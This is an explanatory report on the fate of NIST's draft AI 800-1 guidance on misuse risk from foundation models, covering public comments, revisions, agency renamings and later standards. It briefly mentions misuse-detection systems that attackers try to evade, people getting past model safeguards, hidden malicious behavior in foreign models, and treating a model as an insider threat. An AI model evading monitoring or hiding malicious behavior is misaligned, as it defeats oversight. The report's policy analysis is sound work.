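Schuett and colleagues also saw large benefits in open models, including for research and outside oversight, but wanted firmer limits on releasing them. They noted that publication is irreversible and that a developer cannot keep a published model away from terrorists or authoritarian governments. They recommended that developers consider alternatives to open release, assess the risks more thoroughly beforehand, and not publish the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones. A company could reconsider releasing a model once a stronger one existed.

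AISI moved closer to the Alliance's position. It adopted marginal risk, described the roles of other companies, and told developers to consider how they release a model when planning how to monitor it. The AI Alliance later said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. AISI did not adopt the GovAI researchers' rule against publishing the most capable models, but suggested offering a model through an online service first to learn about its effects.

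In the second draft, AISI also removed a plain warning that sharing weights can significantly limit a developer's options for monitoring and responding to misuse. It still warns in an appendix that options to withdraw a public model are severely limited. In the same appendix, it suggests that developers of downloadable models set up a way to receive reports of misuse and work with hosting platforms to counter modified versions intended for misuse.

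These changes partly met a request to tailor the guidance to both open and closed models. Omaar (2024) made the request in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF. None of these comments came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon, so they are not evidence of what those companies thought.

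### Watching for misuse

After release, Juniper's developer monitors its service under Objective 6. AISI suggests using cheap automated scans first and having people check what the scans flag, which saves money and lets staff read fewer private conversations. Monitoring an account over time can reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single request. AISI also recommends testing the detection system regularly, since attackers will try to evade it. Developers of downloadable models have to rely more on news reports, online forums and security advisories.

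EPIC thought AISI paid too little attention to privacy and asked for specific recommendations under all seven objectives. AISI still tells developers to protect users' privacy while monitoring them, but it gives few details on how.

The developer should also decide in advance who will respond to an incident and how. For severe risks, AISI suggests practice drills. IAPS had wanted a separate objective, with more detailed guidance, for responding to misuse, but AISI kept monitoring and response together. IAPS had also asked AISI to reorganize the objectives around the life of a model. AISI kept their basic order and added a diagram matching the objectives to stages of development. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had made a similar request about timing, and its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the additional detail.

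Two commenters asked for guidance on AI agents. Schuett and colleagues pointed out that an agent's written output may look harmless while its actions cause damage. They suggested monitoring the effects of those actions and having agents identify themselves to the people and software they deal with. Omaar was concerned that misuse could spread through networks of agents. AISI did not add a practice for either problem.

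Outside researchers can find weaknesses a developer missed, but trying to break a model's safeguards may violate the developer's terms of service. Both drafts therefore recommend a safe harbor, a public promise not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure policy. The developer may also give vetted researchers a version with fewer safeguards and pay bounties for the flaws they find.

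AISI's first draft had a separate practice on protecting employees who report problems. In the second draft, AISI widened this to include reports from the public. It also suggested that companies keep an internal record of weaknesses in their tests and safeguards and of errors in their disclosures.

### Reporting to others

Under Objective 7, the developer publishes regular reports on its tests, safeguards and decisions, leaving out details that would endanger the public or make a safeguard ineffective. In the second draft, AISI added the results of post-release tests to what these reports should cover. Juniper's developer would also explain how other companies should manage the risk when they build products on the model.

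AISI considerably weakened another practice under this objective. The first draft called for developers to share information about their risk management with people who were independent of the company's development and release decisions and had the power to hold it accountable, for example by making its failings public. The second draft drops the condition that recipients be independent. Developers instead share the information "as appropriate" with other developers and companies in the supply chain, with the stated purpose of advancing the science of AI safety.

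Omaar asked AISI to include a way of reporting misuse after release, but Practice 7.3 of the first draft already recommended sending verified reports to AI incident databases. In the second draft, AISI added other model developers as possible recipients and changed the practice's title from reporting "incidents and hazards" to reporting "misuse incidents".

Schuett and colleagues had instead wanted reporting to include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. For example, they would want the developer to report a case where someone gets past Juniper's safeguards and obtains dangerous advice but never acts on it. Under AISI's version, the developer can choose whether to report such a case, because the developer defines which events to report.

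They also wanted companies to give the government certain information before a release, including the estimated misuse risk and what officials could do to reduce it. AISI mentions national security authorities only as possible recipients of sensitive documentation. CAIP asked in the first round who the documentation was for, and in 2025 it was still asking which documents developers should share beyond their public reports.

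## What happened to the guidance after January 2025

NIST has neither finalized AI 800-1 nor withdrawn it. As of early December 2026, the second draft is still the latest version, almost two years after the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) published it. Since then the institute has changed its name twice, and NIST has turned to narrower documents about testing and monitoring AI.

### The loss of the executive order

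AISI published the second draft on January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump took office. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and 77 other orders and memoranda on his first day, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

The revocation did not by itself cancel the draft. Trump told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, including AI 800-1, and to rescind, replace or amend those actions where appropriate. He also gave the National Security Advisor 45 days to recommend which of the previous administration's national security memoranda to rescind. This put AISI's other presidential authority, the October 2024 memorandum on AI, in doubt. The statute on NIST's functions was unaffected, so NIST could still have finished the guidance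 without the order.

At first it seemed to be doing so. NIST updated its announcement of the draft on February 4, two weeks after the revocation, and was still inviting comments until March 15.

### Comments on the second draft

Four nonprofits that commented in this round welcomed the draft and asked AISI to go further. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group and member of AISI's consortium, focused on who assesses risk. AISI had just made independence optional for red teams. CDT wanted developers to consult independent experts when writing threat profiles and designing tests, include them in red teams, and let independent evaluators examine a model before its release. It accepted that some information is too sensitive to share freely, but argued that employees should not be the only ones assessing risk because they have a strong interest in the outcome.

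CDT also wanted AISI to say that experts can include social scientists. For example, a threat profile for sexual abuse imagery depends on how offenders usually make and distribute it, which technical tests of a model cannot show.

The most useful technical proposal came from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2PD, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). AISI had listed safeguards for chemical and biological risks without explaining how a developer would know which ones work. The center suggested uplift studies in which groups of participants use versions of the same model with different levels of protection. If people with a heavily protected version did about as well as people with no model, and those with an unprotected version did much better, the safeguards would have removed most of the added risk. This is better evidence than the share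 of harmful requests a safeguard blocks, because it also measures how much help still gets through. These studies would be expensive, though, because each extra group needs enough participants to give a clear result.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) dealt with the same problem after release. The think tank proposed a new Practice 6.6, under which developers would track the misuse they catch, the misuse they initially miss and why their protections fail, then update their methods and share what they learn. AISI had already recommended regular tests of detection systems, and the new practice would have extended this to the developer's whole response.

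Several requests concerned risks that the draft left out or barely mentioned:

- The Johns Hopkins center wanted the guidance to cover large biological AI models, which analyze or generate biological sequences and structures. It considered them the greatest source of risk from newly designed pathogens, and it also wanted tests of whether a general-purpose model could help non-experts use them.
- It asked for more attention to accidents, since most people who use a model for biology mean no harm. It also worried that developers might run dangerous experiments to confirm their test results, and asked NIST to recommend explicitly against tests that involve making dangerous pathogens.
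- The Institute for Security and Technology wanted AISI to add AI agents to its list of challenges, because they make it harder to say who is liable for harm. It also suggested treating a model itself as a possible insider threat.
- The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) accepted the focus on misuse but asked for a companion document on misalignment and loss of control.

Two of CAIP's five main requests repeated earlier ones, for risk thresholds and for clearer rules on sharing documents. The other three were for a commitment not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith, reporting of security incidents as well as confirmed misuse, and an appendix with examples of different ways to release a model.

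CDT thought vague documentation often fails the people it is meant for. It asked AISI to explain each record's purpose and to have developers consult the people meant to read it. It also repeated a privacy concern from the first round and pointed to monitoring methods that show developers only anonymized, aggregated information about what users ask.

The Institute for Security and Technology wanted to divide a model's life more finely, into seven stages. It argued that AISI's stages overlapped, which made it hard to match a protective measure to the right moment. It also argued that following voluntary guidelines makes commercial sense, because the government is a large customer and will probably favor companies with strong security and safety practices.

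NIST does not appear to have responded to any of these comments. After the first round of comments, it published a new draft with a summary of its changes, but it did not publish a third version after the second round.

### From AISI to CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and remain within NIST. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he argued that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

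Lutnick's complaint is inaccurate as a description of AI 800-1. The guidance was voluntary, and the second draft no longer recommended that developers set a limit on risk. The complaint fits better with the worry that lawmakers might later turn such guidance into rules.

Others who welcomed the change saw more continuity. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie praised the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and took it as a sign of bipartisan support for the work. Carvao (2025) disagreed in an opinion piece that July because he thought the new name marked a turn away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" and toward speed and competitiveness.

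MacKenzie's argument about testing was the stronger one. The Commerce Department told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The second draft's two specialized appendices cover these same risks. The department also told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems.

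But Carvao's description fits the rest of the mission. CAISI was to assess foreign AI systems, look for hidden malicious behavior in them, and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The department did not mention the draft of AI 800-1, nor did it ask CAISI to advise developers on how much risk to accept, when to hold back a model or what to tell the public, which are central subjects of the draft.

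### Still a draft

Some of the NIST pages that mention the draft are weak evidence of its status. *Guidelines* (NIST, 2024), the old institute's page of guidance, still invites comments on the second draft by March 2025, but the page has not been updated since January 17, 2025, so this mainly shows neglect. NIST's March 2, 2026 list of current drafts includes both drafts of AI 800-1 (NIST, 2026). The list also includes drafts from 2019 and 2020, so being listed does not mean that anyone is still working on a document.

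NIST's list of the center's announcements includes the release of the second draft in January 2025 and nothing about AI 800-1 after that, although the list continues to November 2026.

NIST still planned to use the text after the renaming. In August 2025 it published a concept paper on security control overlays, which adapt standard cybersecurity measures to particular kinds of system. Friedman (2025) reported in *NIST concept paper details plans to develop AI-focused overlays of foundational publications* that the plan covered five uses of AI. According to the trade news site Executive Gov, NIST intended to draw on "Draft NIST AI 800-1" and three other sources. Parts of the guidance could therefore reach companies through other documents even if NIST never finishes the draft.

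### What later NIST documents cover

NIST continued the AI 800 series with documents on narrower subjects. The next was AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents it as advice for technical staff on choosing and running benchmarks, and on analyzing and reporting the results. The advice applies to tests of any ability, dangerous or not.

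CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, though emails might still be subject to public disclosure. Outsiders may therefore be unable to compare what commenters asked for with what changed, as they could with AI 800-1, whose comments were public.

NIST argues in AI 800-3 that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyze test results. AI 800-4 draws on workshops and a literature review to survey how organizations monitor AI systems after release and what makes this difficult. It reports findings, whereas Objective 6 of AI 800-1 recommends particular actions.

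Two documents from November 2026 relate more closely to misuse. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the first, a report on a May workshop where more than 400 participants discussed attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI.) NIST identified several areas for future work, including helping developers prepare for incidents and dividing responsibilities more clearly between developers, deployers and users. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened the second for comment, a draft on uplift studies, which AI 800-1 also covers.

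| Document | Date and status | Closest part of AI 800-1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2, automated benchmarks | First draft published January 30, 2026; comments closed March 31 | Objective 4 (measurement) |
| AI 800-3, statistics for evaluations | Published early 2026 | Objective 4 |
| AI 800-4, monitoring after release | Published early 2026 | Objective 6 (monitoring and response) |
| IR 8621, incident management | Workshop report, announced November 2, 2026 | Objectives 6 and 7 (response and disclosure) |
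| SP 2400-801, uplift studies | First draft published November 24, 2026; comments close February 22, 2027 | Objective 4 |

NIST has kept working on how to measure a model's capabilities and how to monitor for problems after release. It has not published a comparable successor to Objective 2 or Objective 5, in which a developer decides how much risk to accept, which safeguards the model needs and whether to release it.

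### A classified approach to cyber risk

President Trump took up part of that question in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security officials develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. A model that meets a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

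The order resembles AISI's suggestion that verified defenders should get early access to models that are very good at cyberattacks. Unlike the second draft, it sets a capability threshold that leads to a specific action. But the threshold is classified, so outsiders can't judge whether it is sensible. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, while AI 800-1 also addresses chemical and biological weapons and other forms of misuse.

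Liu, who wrote the federation's analysis, objected that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards and decides which models meet them. She proposed having federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centers have relevant expertise and do not depend on money from AI developers. She considered the added delay manageable because the centers already have secure facilities and government contracts. She also wanted NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none.

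Despite its age, AI 800-1 is still the more useful document for developers outside this process, because anyone can read it and criticize its reasoning.

### A second new name and a vacant post

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the fall of 2026, though NIST has not given an exact date. The change followed a September executive order on the term "super intelligence", discussed in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence* by September 30. The center's new name appeared in October in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction.

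*What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate. Hammond defended it in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, written on behalf of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He argued that "artificial intelligence" covers everything from spam filters to chess programs, while the new term singles out persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several ways. NIST uses the term more loosely than Hammond does. Its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* keeps CAISI's mission almost word for word but replaces "AI" with "SI".

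The center's leadership has changed more than its mission. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 8, reports that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April and that the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since served as acting director. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

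Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the news agency she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both sides could be right, since a better-funded center could still have less freedom to publish unwelcome results.

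The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress began asking why. The center still published some material, including an announcement about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on August 14, and the draft on uplift studies, which came out two weeks after the story. The lack of a permanent director may help explain why AI 800-1 has made no progress in 2026, but it cannot explain why NIST did not finish the guidance in 2025.

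The administration still prefers voluntary measures. In September, Trump asked leading AI companies to practice "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact, but his administration has not said how it will check whether they do.

### Duties in California and Europe

Some of the practices AISI recommended have become legal requirements elsewhere. Under Objective 7, AISI suggested that developers publish regular transparency reports. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a report whenever they release a new model of this kind. The report must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. Each violation of the law can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

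The margin of safety in Objective 5 has the closest match in Europe. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to setting criteria in advance for which risks they will accept, and to allowing a safety margin when they decide whether a model meets those criteria. The code therefore applies the margin to a defined limit, which the second draft of AI 800-1 does not provide. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable models, and following the code is one way to show compliance.

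Neither provision depends on AI 800-1, so companies would have to comply even if NIST withdrew it. But SB 53 also requires large developers to explain publicly how they incorporate national standards into their safety frameworks. The case for treating AI 800-1 as such a standard would have been stronger if NIST had finalized it.
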